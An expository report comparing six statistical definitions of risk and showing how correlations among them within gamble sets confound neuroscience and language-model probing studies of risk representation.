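# Telling Six Definitions of Risk Apart: Variance, Standard Deviation, Coefficient of Variation, Entropy, Loss Probability and Range in Gamble Sets

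## What a risk code is, and why correlated definitions hide it

A gamble is a list of possible payoffs and their probabilities. Suppose one gamble pays 10 or 90 points on a fair coin flip, and another pays 40 or 60. Both have an expected value (EV), the probability-weighted average payoff, of 50 points. Whether the 10-or-90 gamble is riskier, and by how much, depends on which of the six definitions of risk one uses.

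| Definition | What it measures | 10 or 90 | 40 or 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | The average squared distance of the payoffs from the EV, weighted by probability | 1,600 | 100 |
| Standard deviation (SD) | The square root of variance, which is in points again | 40 | 10 |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | The SD as a proportion of the EV | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Outcome entropy | How unpredictable the outcome is, going by the probabilities alone, in bits | 1 | 1 |
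| Loss probability | The total probability of payoffs below zero | 0 | 0 |
| Range | The highest possible payoff minus the lowest | 80 | 20 |

The 10-or-90 gamble is sixteen times as risky as the other by variance, and four times as risky by SD, CV or range. The two are equally risky by entropy, since each is a single coin toss, and neither carries any risk by loss probability.

### Risk codes, encoding models and probes

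A risk code is the quantity that, on some researcher's claim, activity in a brain or an artificial neural network represents when it represents risk. Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues (2008), in *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, review a well-known candidate. Two macaques saw pictures, each of which announced a drop of juice with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, while the experimenters recorded from single dopamine neurons. In at least a third of the neurons a slow activation built up between picture and juice, and it was strongest at a probability of 0.5. The reviewers take it for a signal of risk, measured as SD or variance. But entropy also peaks at 0.5, as they note, so this experiment alone leaves at least three codes standing. (A further test with even-chance gambles counts against entropy, which is constant there, but SD and variance still rise together.)

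To represent a number, activity must also do more than match it. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) say that activity represents something when it serves to convey that information to later stages, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Researchers usually start with a weaker test, a regression, which they can run in either direction.

An encoding model predicts activity from properties of the stimulus. The usual method is to model activity as a weighted sum of these properties, fit the weights on part of the data, and test how well they predict activity in the rest (Nakai, Constant-Varlet and Prado, 2024, *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience*). With gambles as stimuli, the properties would be EV, variance, entropy and so on. A decoding model does the reverse and predicts the stimulus from activity. In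 work on artificial networks, decoding models are called probes, and they are far more common than encoding models, according to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

A linear probe for a continuous quantity such as variance subtracts each unit's average from its activation, multiplies the result by a weight, and adds up these products and a constant. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use probes of this form on language models, and they caution that a model may not rely on a feature that a probe can read out. To guard against memorisation, they train a second probe alongside each one, using labels assigned at random to the input types, and subtract its score from the first probe's.

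That control does not rule out a correlated definition. Suppose a network's activations encode the SD of a gamble perfectly and nothing else about it. In a set of gambles where SD and CV correlate at 0.9, a linear probe for the CV will still reach an R² of 0.81, predicting 81 per cent of the variation in CV. At a correlation of 0.99, it will reach 0.98. The probe has memorised nothing, so it will do just as well on new gambles of the same kind. Similarly, an encoding model that contains only the CV will capture 81 or 98 per cent of whatever activity the SD explains. This is why Kriegeskorte and Douglas hold that the success of a single model constrains theory only weakly, and that researchers have to test many models against one another.

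### What correlation does to a regression weight

The correlation between two risk measures across a gamble set describes how closely their paired values, one pair per gamble, lie along a straight line. It depends on the choice of gambles as much as on the definitions of the measures.

The natural remedy for rival definitions is to put them into one encoding model and compare their weights. It works badly when the measures are collinear, that is, so strongly correlated that the analyst cannot credit an effect to one of them. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, gives the variance of a regression weight as

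σ² / [(1 − R²) × Σx²]

Here σ² is the variance that the regression leaves unexplained, and Σx² is the sum of the measure's squared deviations from its mean across all observations. R² is now the share of that measure's variation which the other measures in the regression predict. The factor 1/(1 − R²) is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. It is the ratio of the weight's variance to what that variance would be if the measure were uncorrelated with the others. The weight's standard error grows with the square root of the VIF, and the t-value used to test significance shrinks by the same factor.

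With only two measures in the regression, R² is the square of their correlation:

| Correlation | R² | VIF | Standard error grows by a factor of | A t-value of 5 falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 2.29 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 50.3 | 7.09 | 0.7 |

A correlation of 0.5 between the two measures makes an effect only slightly harder to detect. At 0.9, a very clear effect becomes borderline, and at 0.99 it can't be distinguished from noise, even though the two measures together may predict the activity very well.

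Textbooks often treat a variance inflation factor (VIF) above 10, or even above 4, as a sign of a problem with a regression. O'Brien objects that the VIF is only one term in the formula for a coefficient's variance. He compares two regressions. The first has a VIF of 1.25, 100 cases and a t-value of 3.00, and its predictors explain 40 per cent of the variance in the outcome. The second has a VIF of 20, but it has 397 cases and its predictors explain 90 per cent. All else equal, its t-value is 3.67, so the regression with the higher VIF gives the stronger result. More data of the same sort make the estimates more precise, unless the collinearity is perfect.

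Making up for a VIF of 50 takes roughly fifty times as many observations, and whether a researcher can collect that many depends on the subject. *Discriminating Formal Representations of Risk in Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Fukunaga, Purcell and Brown, 2018) gave each participant 180 trials in a brain scanner. Fifty times that is 9,000 trials, which is impractical for a person in a scanner but easy to run on a language model.

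Yet a large sample only makes the weights more precise, and they can still mislead. When two measures correlate at 0.99, the regression can separate them only by the small part in which they differ. If activity levels off at high payoffs, or departs from the linear model in some other way, that departure can correlate with this small part and shift the weight from one definition to the other. It is safer to choose gambles in which the measures differ a lot. This is possible because the experimenter writes the gambles, whereas regression textbooks mostly cover data that the analyst has to take as they come, such as the figures for all large cities in one year.

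### Three ways in which a test can fail

Whether better gambles would help depends on why two definitions go together in the first place.

Sometimes an identity ties two definitions together. Variance is always the square of the SD, so no gamble can have a higher SD but a lower variance than another. Because the relationship is curved, the correlation stays a little below 1 and the software still returns two weights. For four gambles with SDs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, SD and variance correlate at 0.98, which gives a VIF of about 32. Given enough data, such a regression can show whether activity grows in step with the SD or with its square. An identity can also hold for only one kind of gamble. In even-chance gambles the range is always twice the SD, as the table of the two opening gambles shows (80 and 40, 20 and 10). This relationship is a straight line, so R² is exactly 1 and, as the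 CBU statistics Wiki's *Collinearity* explains, the regression equation cannot be solved. Adding gambles of another form breaks this tie.

In other cases the measures merely happen to correlate in the chosen set. Fukunaga and colleagues wanted to separate variance, loss probability and the largest possible loss (a quantity outside the six). They began with four gambles, all with an EV of $30, but the three properties were still correlated, so they added a fifth gamble designed to break the correlations. In the values they print for the first four, the largest possible loss correlates with each of the other two properties at about 0.7 in absolute value. A single correlation of that size gives a VIF of only 2. But variance and loss probability are almost uncorrelated with each other, so their contributions to predicting the largest loss add up. Together they predict it with an R² of about 0.975,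 which gives a VIF of about 40. Checking a gamble set therefore requires regressing each measure on all the others, because pairwise correlations can understate the problem.

In *Deconstructing risk*, Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2011) manipulated variance independently of skewness, the asymmetry of the payoffs around the EV. They found that parietal cortex was sensitive to variance, while prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum were sensitive to skewness. If variance and skewness had risen and fallen together across the gambles, the researchers could not have assigned them to different regions.

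Finally, a measure may not vary in the set at all. Σx² is then zero, the formula for the weight's variance divides by zero, and no amount of data will produce evidence for or against that measure. Entropy and loss probability do not vary between the two opening gambles. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) uses gambles in which loss probability and range do not vary. The language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct made 3,000 choices between gambles that could each pay $0, $50 or $100, with probabilities drawn at random, so the range is always $100 and a loss never occurs. This is not a fault in that study, which set out to find and shift the model's preferences, but it would be a fault in a study that borrowed the gambles to compare definitions of risk. A constant measure is easy to overlook because its correlation with any other measure is undefined,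 so no worrying correlation appears.

### Why the choice of definition matters

Definitions that agree within one set of gambles predict different responses outside it. Adding 100 points to both payoffs of the 10-or-90 gamble leaves the SD at 40 but lowers the CV from 0.8 to 0.27. Activity that follows the CV should therefore drop to a third, while activity that follows the SD should not change. Subtracting 20 points instead, so that the gamble pays −10 or 70, also leaves the SD at 40 but raises the loss probability from 0 to 0.5. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend the same kind of test for pictures. A decoder that tells cats from dogs may be using the ears or the eyes, and they would find out which by testing it on artificial images that contain only some of the distinguishing features.

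*Risky Curves* (Friedman, Isaac and colleagues, 2014) separates two meanings of risk. One is the possibility of harm, which is the ordinary meaning and also prevails in medicine, engineering and insurance. The other is dispersion, a meaning that took hold among economists in the second half of the twentieth century. People are averse to possible harm by definition, since an outcome that someone prefers is hardly a harm to them, but they may dislike dispersion, like it or not care. Fukunaga and colleagues give the example of an equal chance of $1 million or $2 million, which has an enormous variance but no outcome that anyone would mind.

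Of the six definitions, only loss probability clearly fits the meaning of risk as harm, and it leaves out the size of the loss. The other five describe spread or unpredictability. None of them has to match how risky a gamble seems. Schonberg, Fox and Poldrack (2011) report in *Mind the gap* that perceived riskiness can change while variance stays constant, depending on the size of the payoffs, whether people see them as gains or losses, and skewness.

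Everyday use of "risk" leans towards harm, though less than the dictionary suggests. Wulff and Mata (2022), in *On the semantic representation of risk*, asked 1,205 people in Germany for the words they associate with "risk". Forty-three per cent answered "danger", far more than gave any other word for a threat, but a cluster of mostly favourable words such as "money", "profit" and "fun" made up 30 per cent of all answers. The favourable cluster was larger than the threatening one in English-language data. Answers were gloomier in a medical setting, where *The Representation of Risk in Routine Medical Experience* reports "surgery" and "disease" among the leading associations and nothing statistical among the most frequent.

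This gap may matter in practice for a language model, which learned the word "risk" from text. Zhu and colleagues built one direction in Gemma's activations from the contrast between words for risk and words for safety, and others from the model's own responses to gambles. Adding the word-based direction to the model's activations barely changed its choices in four test gambles, while adding the gamble-based directions moved those choices towards or away from the risky option. The evidence is thin because it comes from one main model and four gambles, and the word-based method may have failed for other reasons. Still, a researcher who finds where a network represents the word "risk" should not assume that it represents the spread of a gamble's payoffs in the same place.

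## The six definitions and what changes each of them

All six definitions reduce a gamble's payoffs and probabilities to a single number, so one gamble is enough to show how they differ. The example gamble pays −10 points with probability 0.25, 30 points with probability 0.5 and 150 points with probability 0.25. Its EV is 0.25 × (−10) + 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 150 = 50 points. In the formulas, x is a payoff, p is its probability and Σ is a sum over the payoffs.

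| Definition | Formula | Calculation | Value and unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Σ p(x − EV)² | 0.25 × (−60)² + 0.5 × (−20)² + 0.25 × 100² | 3,600 squared points |
| SD | √variance | √3,600 | 60 points |
| CV | SD / EV | 60 / 50 | 1.2, no unit |
| Outcome entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 | 1.5 bits |
| Loss probability | Σ p over payoffs below zero | 0.25, for the payoff of −10 | 0.25, no unit |
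| Range | highest x − lowest x | 150 − (−10) | 160 points |

Entropy is the average surprise of a gamble's outcomes. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 2 bits when p is 0.25.

The CV is undefined when the EV is zero and very large when the EV is close to zero. If every payoff in the example were 49 points lower, the EV would be 1 point and the CV would be 60, although the spread would be the same. One or two gambles with an EV this close to zero can dominate a regression.

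Loss probability depends on where one draws the line between a loss and a gain, which this report sets at zero. Brachinger and Weber (1997), in *Risk as a primitive*, a survey of risk measures, define a loss more generally as any payoff at or below a target that the decision maker chooses. For someone who hopes for at least 40 points, payoffs of −10 and 30 both fall short, with a combined probability of 0.75.

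### Where the measures come from

The earliest definition of risk as dispersion known to Schaefer (1978), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About "Risk"?*, is from Tetens, who in 1786 suggested half the average distance of the payoffs from their mean. Markowitz's work on portfolios in the 1950s made variance and SD the usual measures in finance. In the simplest model of this kind, as Weber (2016) describes it, a person is willing to pay the EV of a gamble minus b times its variance, where b is how much that person dislikes risk.

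Schaefer mentions a 1966 experiment in which Pollatsek used the range as an indicator of risk, and a 1957 definition by Redlich that equated risk with the chance of loss. Entropy comes from communication theory, and Brachinger and Weber list it among the "naive" risk measures, which people used without deriving them from any theory of risk.

The CV has long been a descriptive statistic, but its use as a measure of risk sensitivity in both humans and animals owes much to a 2004 article by Weber, Shafir and Blais. Cox and Sadiraj object in *On the Coefficient of Variation as a Measure of Risk Sensitivity* that the CV violates first-order stochastic dominance, the principle that one should not reject a gamble that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given payoff and more likely to reach some. A sure 100 points has a CV of 0, and an even chance of 100 or 200 points has a CV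 of 0.33. Someone who always chooses the lower CV will take the sure 100, even though the gamble cannot pay less and may pay 200. So will someone who always chooses the lower variance, SD or range. The objection therefore applies to using any of these measures as the only rule for choosing, but a brain could still keep track of the CV and weigh it against the EV.

Brachinger and Weber cite Stone's result that variance and loss probability are both special cases of one formula, the average of |x − r|ᵏ, counting only payoffs up to some cut-off. Setting r to the EV and k to 2, with no cut-off, gives the variance. Setting k to 0 and counting only payoffs below zero gives the loss probability, because every loss then counts as 1 whatever its size. Setting k to 1 and r to zero, with the same cut-off, gives the expected loss, which is 2.5 points in the example. Taking the kth root of the formula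 gives a second family of measures, which includes the SD.

### What happens when the gamble changes

The next table applies five changes to the example gamble. In the last column, the player takes the gamble twice, independently, and receives the sum of the two payoffs.

| Measure | Original | Payoffs doubled | 50 points added | Signs reversed | 30 split into 29 and 31 | Played twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
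| EV | 50 | 100 | 100 | −50 | 50 | 100 |
| Variance | 3,600 | 14,400 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600.5 | 7,200 |
| SD | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 84.9 |
| CV | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Entropy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.38 |
| Loss probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Range | 160 | 320 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 320 |

Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number k multiplies the variance by k² and the SD and range by k, but does not change the CV, entropy or loss probability. For example, converting payoffs from dollars to cents multiplies them by k = 100.

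Adding a constant to every payoff does not change variance, SD, range or entropy. The CV changes because the EV does. Loss probability changes only if some payoff crosses zero. In the example, adding 50 points removes the loss, while adding 5 points shrinks it but leaves its probability at 0.25.

Reversing the signs turns gains into losses, so the loss probability becomes the original probability of a gain. The CV becomes negative, unless the researcher divides by the absolute value of the EV, in which case it stays at 1.2. Anyone who presents the same gambles as gains and as losses has to choose between these conventions before the analysis, because the choice changes how the CV correlates with other variables.

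Splitting one payoff into two nearly equal ones raises entropy but barely changes the other five measures. An even chance of 0 or 100 has an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 2,500. If the 100 is replaced by 99 and 101, each with probability 0.25, the entropy rises to 1.5 bits and the variance to 2,500.5. Entropy would rise just as much with 99.99 and 100.01, but not at all if the two payoffs were equal. It depends only on how many different outcomes there are and how evenly the probability is spread over them, not on how far apart they are. This makes entropy the easiest of the six to vary on its own, but a researcher has to decide which outcomes count as different.

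Rescaling the payoffs does not change entropy when a gamble has a list of separate payoffs. Brachinger and Weber give the formula for continuous payoffs, which replaces p with a probability density. Under that formula, doubling all payoffs adds exactly 1 bit. Claims about entropy in a paper on continuous payoffs may therefore be false for the gambles in a typical experiment, and vice versa.

Playing twice and doubling the payoffs are different operations, though both raise the EV from 50 to 100. The variances of independent payoffs add, so playing twice raises the SD only by a factor of √2 and lowers the CV by the same factor. In the example, the loss probability drops to 0.06 because the player has a net loss only after losing both times.

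### Variance against SD

Variance is the square of the SD, so the two always rank gambles in the same order. Results that depend only on order, such as a rank correlation, a judgement about which of two gambles is riskier, or a finding that a neuron fires more when the payoffs are further apart, therefore support both definitions or neither. Only the shape of the response, such as whether it rises linearly with SD or with variance, can favour one over the other.

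Two levels of spread cannot show whether activity changes linearly with SD or with variance. Suppose that activity is 5 at an SD of 10 and 8 at an SD of 20. Both 2 + 0.3 × SD and 4 + 0.01 × variance fit these points perfectly. A third level separates them, since at an SD of 30 the first formula predicts 11 and the second 13. A sure payoff can serve as the third level because its SD and variance are both zero, so the formulas predict 2 and 4.

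The levels should also be far apart. For three gambles with SDs of 40, 45 and 50, variance is so close to a linear function of SD that the VIF is about 970. For SDs of 0, 20 and 40, the VIF is 13, which a moderately large experiment can overcome.

Even then the answer rests on an assumption about how activity relates to the quantity it encodes. A unit that encoded variance and responded in proportion to its square root would produce the same data as a unit that encoded the SD and responded in proportion to that. If the code is logarithmic, the distinction disappears altogether. The logarithm of the variance is exactly twice the logarithm of the SD, so a weight of 0.5 on the one gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the other, for every possible gamble. They are then one hypothesis written in two ways, and the choice between them has no empirical content. (The CV remains distinct,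 as its logarithm is that of the SD minus that of the EV.)

### How far the SD and the range can part

The SD is never more than half the range. Every payoff lies within half the range of the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most the square of half the range. The variance is the average squared distance from the EV, and it is no larger, because the EV is the point that makes this average as small as possible. Taking square roots gives the bound.

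The SD reaches its upper bound, half the range, only if the gamble has two possible payoffs with equal probability. In the example gamble, the SD is 60 and half the range is 80, because a payoff between the extremes has a probability of one half.

A gamble with only two payoffs can also stay below the bound if its probabilities are unequal. Its SD is the range times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of either payoff. The square root is 0.5 when the payoffs are equally likely, 0.3 when p is 0.1, and about 0.1 when p is 0.01. An experimenter can therefore hold the range constant and bring the SD as close to zero as desired by making one payoff rare enough.

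### What people judge to be risky

Every measure so far is calculated from the gamble. The psychologist Clyde Coombs instead treated risk as a perception that researchers could measure by asking people, an approach that Weber, Anderson and Birnbaum (1992) call a marked departure from the financial models. The studies that followed test whether the calculated measures match what people mean when they call one gamble riskier than another.

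In 1970 Pollatsek and Tversky derived a measure of judged risk from a set of axioms, which Schaefer sets out. They assumed that a person can rank all gambles by risk without contradiction, and that combining two gambles with the same independent third one does not change which of them is riskier. They also assumed that adding a sure gain makes a gamble less risky. Finally, among gambles with an EV of zero, multiplying the payoffs by a number above 1 had to raise the risk without disturbing the order. Together with some technical conditions, these assumptions allow only one kind of measure:

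risk = θ × variance − (1 − θ) × EV

θ is above 0 and at most 1, and it differs from person to person. A single judgement is enough to find it. If someone considers an even chance of −10 or 30 points exactly as risky as not gambling, then θ × 400 must equal (1 − θ) × 10, so θ is about 0.024. The formula uses variance instead of SD because the axioms require the risks of independent gambles to add up. Variances do this, unlike SDs, as the last column of the table of changes illustrates.

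The EV term in the formula may look odd because it gives a sure gain a negative risk. Schaefer defends it with the claim that most people judge an even chance of winning or losing $200 to be riskier than an even chance of winning $300 or losing $100. The second gamble is the first with $100 added. Both have the same variance, SD, range and entropy, and both have a loss probability of 0.5. The CV cannot be compared because it is undefined for the first gamble. So none of the six measures can explain this judgement, even though it seems obvious.

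Experiments support the example. According to Schaefer, Coombs and Huang found in 1970 that judged risk fell for 26 of 28 people when a constant was added to the payoffs. In *A Descriptive Measure of Risk*, Weber (1988) multiplied the payoffs of low-stakes gambles by 1, 2 or 4, which significantly affected the risk ratings of five of her ten participants. She suspected that the stakes were too low to affect the others. Of the six measures, only variance, SD and range change when payoffs are multiplied, and adding a constant changes none of them. None of the six alone can therefore account for both effects, but Pollatsek and Tversky's combination of variance and EV can.

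### Skewness as a seventh candidate

That combination failed a different test in 1971, when Coombs and Bowen kept the EV and variance of gambles fixed and found that judged risk still varied systematically with skewness. Schaefer notes that Pollatsek and Tversky had anticipated this problem and suggested that their theory might hold only for symmetric gambles. In an earlier experiment by Huang, people's direct rankings of gambles by risk also counted against the theory, but the rankings she inferred from their choices did not.

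Skewness has the formula

Σ p(x − EV)³ / SD³

Skewness has no unit. Cubing each payoff's distance from the EV preserves its sign, so payoffs far above the EV raise the skewness and payoffs far below lower it. The example gamble has a skewness of 0.89. Doubling the payoffs or adding a constant to them does not change that value, and reversing their signs makes it −0.89.

Weber's experiment used the same transformation as Coombs and Bowen's. She began with an even chance of winning or losing $1.50. If p is the probability of winning and q the probability of losing, the win becomes $1.50 × √(q/p) and the loss $1.50 × √(p/q). The EV is then always zero and the SD always $1.50. Three of her five levels show what else happens:

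| Probability of winning | Win | Loss | Skewness | Loss probability | Range | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $3.00 | $0.75 | 1.5 | 0.8 | $3.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 0 | 0.5 | $3.00 | 1 |
| 0.8 | $0.75 | $3.00 | −1.5 | 0.2 | $3.75 | 0.72 |

As skewness falls across these gambles, loss probability also falls and the largest loss grows. If judged risk changes across them, EV and variance are not sufficient to explain it, but the missing factor need not be skewness.

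Luce and Weber (1986), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Conjoint, Expected Risk*, offer an explanation that does not use it. In their measure, each possible gain contributes its probability times (A + B × gainᵏ). Losses contribute in the same way, but with a separate set of values for A, B and k. A payoff of zero contributes a constant. They fitted the measure to Weber's data, in which ten students rated the risk of 30 gambles on four occasions. Each gamble was one of the transformed gambles played twice, so it had three outcomes. In one of the 30, the player won $10.80 with probability 0.64, lost $4.20 with probability 0.32 or lost $19.20 with probability 0.04.

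Luce and Weber's measure fitted all ten students' ratings better than the combination of variance and EV did. Its R² ranged from 0.45 to 0.82 and averaged 0.69, against 0.58 for the combination. Some of this advantage comes from having six adjustable numbers instead of two. After the standard adjustment for this, the averages are 0.62 and 0.56, and the new measure still fits better for every student. A better measure could have explained little more, because the students' own ratings agreed only moderately from one occasion to the next.

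The fitted values indicate that possible losses raised judged risk for every student and possible gains lowered it. The exponent k for losses was 0.3 or less for nine of the ten students, so doubling a loss increased the size-dependent part of its contribution by at most 23 per cent for them. Whether a loss could happen, and how likely it was, mattered much more than its size. Luce and Weber warn against relying on these exponents until someone has tested a wider range of stakes. Still, a formula that treats gains and losses differently, and has no term for skewness, described judgements of gambles that differed strongly in skewness.

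There is also a mathematical reason to keep skewness on the list. Additivity, which led Pollatsek and Tversky to variance, does not rule out skewness, because the numerator of the formula above also adds up across independent gambles. This numerator is the third cumulant, one of a series of quantities that add in this way. *On the Pollatsek-Tversky theorem on risk* (Sholomitsky and Rotar', 1994) connects the theorem with combinations of the higher cumulants.

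The judgement studies are indirect evidence about how the brain encodes risk. Weber left the word "risk" undefined and asked for a gut reaction, so her participants could combine spread and harm in their answers. A brain region might encode variance accurately even if the person's judgement also depends on other things. Symmonds and colleagues found responses to variance and skewness in different brain regions, which is a more direct reason to consider skewness.

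Two gambles without losses can differ in skewness but match on all six measures of risk. For example, one gamble pays 90 points with probability 0.2 and otherwise 40, and another pays 10 points with probability 0.2 and otherwise 60. Both have an EV of 50, a variance of 400, an SD of 20, a CV of 0.4, an entropy of 0.72 bits, a loss probability of zero and a range of 50, but the skewness is 1.5 in the first and −1.5 in the second. If activity differs between them, none of the six measures can explain the difference. It could be due to skewness or to the highest and lowest payoffs, which also differ.

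The pair works because each gamble is the mirror image of the other around the EV. Other gambles with two payoffs allow few such comparisons, because two payoffs and one probability describe them completely. Once the EV and variance are fixed, only one number is left to vary, and skewness, range, entropy and loss probability all depend on it. A gamble with three payoffs has five numbers, so an experimenter who fixes EV and variance can still vary three things. Weber also gives an empirical reason to use more than two payoffs. In her earlier work, judged risk correlated differently with features such as the probability of losing for two-outcome gambles than for five-outcome gambles, and she cautions against studies that use only two-outcome gambles.

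## Which definitions coincide in the gamble sets most studies use

Many experiments on risk use gambles with two payoffs and hold either the probabilities or the payoffs fixed. A monkey or a person in a scanner can learn such gambles quickly. But if only one or two numbers differ between gambles, the six measures can vary only with those numbers, so some of them must rise and fall together. Which ones do so depends on what the experimenter holds fixed.

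### Even-chance gambles

In gambles with two equally likely payoffs, the SD is always half the range and the entropy is 1 bit. If no payoff is negative, the loss probability is zero for every gamble.

If all the gambles also have the same EV, the CV is the SD divided by a constant. SD, CV and range then correlate perfectly, so no analysis can distinguish them. Variance is proportional to the square of each, so it is still strongly correlated with them.

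In *Neural Correlates of Value, Risk, and Risk Aversion Contributing to Decision Making*, Christopoulos, Tobler and colleagues (2009) gave 13 people in a brain scanner the 10-or-90 and the 40-or-60 gamble. On each trial a participant chose between one of the gambles and a safe amount, which the researchers adjusted until that person took the gamble about half the time. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex responded more strongly before choices of the 10-or-90 gamble than before choices of the 40-or-60 gamble. When participants took the safe amount, its response did not differ between the two conditions, although the safe amounts averaged 35 points in one and 49 in the other. This counts against the idea that the region only tracks value. The difference between the gambles also disappeared when the computer told participants which option to take, so the signal may have more to do with choosing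 a risk than with perceiving one.

The researchers define risk as a wider spread of payoffs around the same EV, and they note that their gambles also fit the CV definition. With only two gambles, any two measures that differ between them correlate at 1 or −1. The result therefore fits variance, SD, CV and range equally well, and counts only against entropy and loss probability, which are the same in both gambles.

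It also fits some quantities that are not measures of risk. In an even-chance gamble, the best payoff is the EV plus the SD, and the worst is the EV minus the SD. So if the EV is constant, a region that tracks the best payoff will look exactly like one that tracks the SD. The safe amounts provide a partial check, because a region that tracked the best payoff should have responded differently to 35 and 49 points.

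### Even-chance gambles with more than one EV

In a second experiment with 14 other participants, Christopoulos and colleagues used real money and two levels of EV:

| Gamble | EV | SD | Variance | Range | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15 or £45 | 30 | 15 | 225 | 30 | 0.50 |
| £10 or £50 | 30 | 20 | 400 | 40 | 0.67 |
| £40 or £80 | 60 | 20 | 400 | 40 | 0.33 |
| £30 or £90 | 60 | 30 | 900 | 60 | 0.50 |

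SD and CV are uncorrelated across these four gambles, but the set is still poorly suited to comparing them in an encoding model of brain activity. The model also has to include the EV, because parts of the brain respond to it. The EV correlates with the SD at 0.69 and with the CV at −0.71, and EV and SD together predict the CV with an R² of 0.95, which gives the CV a VIF of 20. A model with an intercept, EV, SD and CV would also have as many weights as there are gambles, so it would fit any four average responses perfectly and leave no data to test it with.

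Christopoulos and colleagues instead compared the two gambles with an EV of £60, and again found a stronger cingulate response to the riskier one. This comparison controls for EV, but when EV is fixed, SD and CV rise in proportion. From the £40-or-£80 gamble to the £30-or-£90 gamble, the SD rises from £20 to £30 and the CV from 0.33 to 0.5, both increases of 50%.

We can learn more by comparing gambles across EVs. Tobler, Christopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Risk-dependent reward value signal in human prefrontal cortex*, studied a lateral prefrontal region that responded more strongly to options with a higher EV. Risk raised the response in people who liked risk and lowered it in people who disliked risk. In one of their experiments, 14 people chose between safe amounts and even-chance gambles with EVs of £30 and £60. When the variance rose from 400 to 900 at an EV of £60, the change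 in response had a strong negative correlation with risk aversion (−0.90). Raising the EV from £30 to £60 at a variance of 400 increased the response, but this change had no significant correlation with risk aversion (−0.24).

The CV does not easily explain the second of these results. Raising the EV at a constant variance halves the CV from 0.67 to 0.33, twice the change in the other comparison, where it rises from 0.33 to 0.5. If the region's response depended on the CV, this drop should have raised activity most in the most risk-averse people, producing a positive correlation. Variance, SD and range don't change, so a response to any of them would produce no correlation. The other experiment, with 15 people, shows the same pattern. Tripling the variance at an EV of 150 points produced a change in activity that correlated with risk aversion at −0.70. Tripling the EV at a constant variance,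 which cuts the CV from 1.73 to 0.58, produced a correlation of −0.10.

This is modest evidence against the CV in one brain region. The samples are small, only two of the 14 people in the choice experiment were risk-seeking, and the argument relies on the absence of a correlation. Tobler and colleagues compared the definitions directly by weighting each with the participants' risk attitudes and measuring how well it predicted the region's activity. Variance, SD and CV did about equally well, and only skewness did significantly worse than variance. An overall fit includes many gambles on which the definitions agree, so it can hide a disagreement that a well-chosen pair of gambles would reveal.

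### Adding sure payoffs to even-chance gambles

O'Neill and Schultz (2018), in *Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons*, used three levels of risk and added sure payoffs. Two monkeys saw pictures in which the height of a black bar stood for an amount of juice. One bar meant the monkey would receive that amount for certain, and two bars meant it would receive one of the two amounts with equal probability. The three risky pictures all had an EV of 0.3 ml, with SDs of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 ml. The three sure amounts were 0.18, 0.3 and 0.42 ml.

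The sure amounts vary the EV without adding risk, which helps separate value from risk. They don't help separate SD, CV and range, because all three are zero for a sure amount and proportional to one another for the risky pictures. Variance correlates with SD at 0.96 across the six pictures.

Entropy is different because it is 1 bit for every risky picture and zero for every sure one. If the six pictures appear equally often, it correlates with the SD at 0.80, which gives a VIF of only 2.75. O'Neill and Schultz included an equivalent of entropy in their regression, although they did not set out to test it. Besides EV and SD, they included the probability of each possible amount, which is 0.5 for the risky pictures and 1 for the sure ones. Entropy is exactly 2 minus twice this probability, so either can replace the other in a regression, with the sign of the weight reversed.

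Of the 126 neurons that responded to the pictures, 42 followed the EV, 21 the probability and 13 the SD. The firing of the 21 "probability" neurons fits entropy equally well, with most of them firing less when entropy is higher. They could also be responding to the number of bars on the screen, which is one for sure amounts and two for risky ones.

The 13 risk neurons are more informative, because their activity varied with the SD after the regression had accounted for probability, and so for entropy as well. But 13 is not a large number, since about six of the 126 neurons would pass O'Neill and Schultz's 5 per cent threshold by chance. Some of the 13 may also have followed the higher of the two amounts, which would give them positive weights for both EV and SD. Only six neurons responded to both, so this could explain at most six of the 13.

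### Even-chance gambles with a gain and a loss

Loss probability is zero in all the gambles so far. Experimenters who study losses often use bets such as an even chance of winning or losing $100. *Activation of the DLPFC Reveals an Asymmetric Effect in Risky Decision Making* (2017) states that most people would refuse this bet and attributes such refusals to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The refusal alone doesn't show that the loss matters, because the bet has a higher variance, SD, entropy, range and loss probability than not betting, and a dislike of any of these would explain it.

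Offering several bets of this form does not test loss probability either, because it is one half in all of them. Entropy stays at 1 bit, and the range is still twice the SD. For a gain G and a loss L, both written as positive amounts, the EV is (G − L)/2 and the SD is (G + L)/2. The CV is therefore (G + L)/(G − L), which is undefined when the gain equals the loss and changes wildly nearby. Here the loss is always $100:

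| Gain | EV | SD | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | −0.5 | 99.5 | −199 |
| $100 | 0 | 100 | undefined |
| $101 | 0.5 | 100.5 | 201 |
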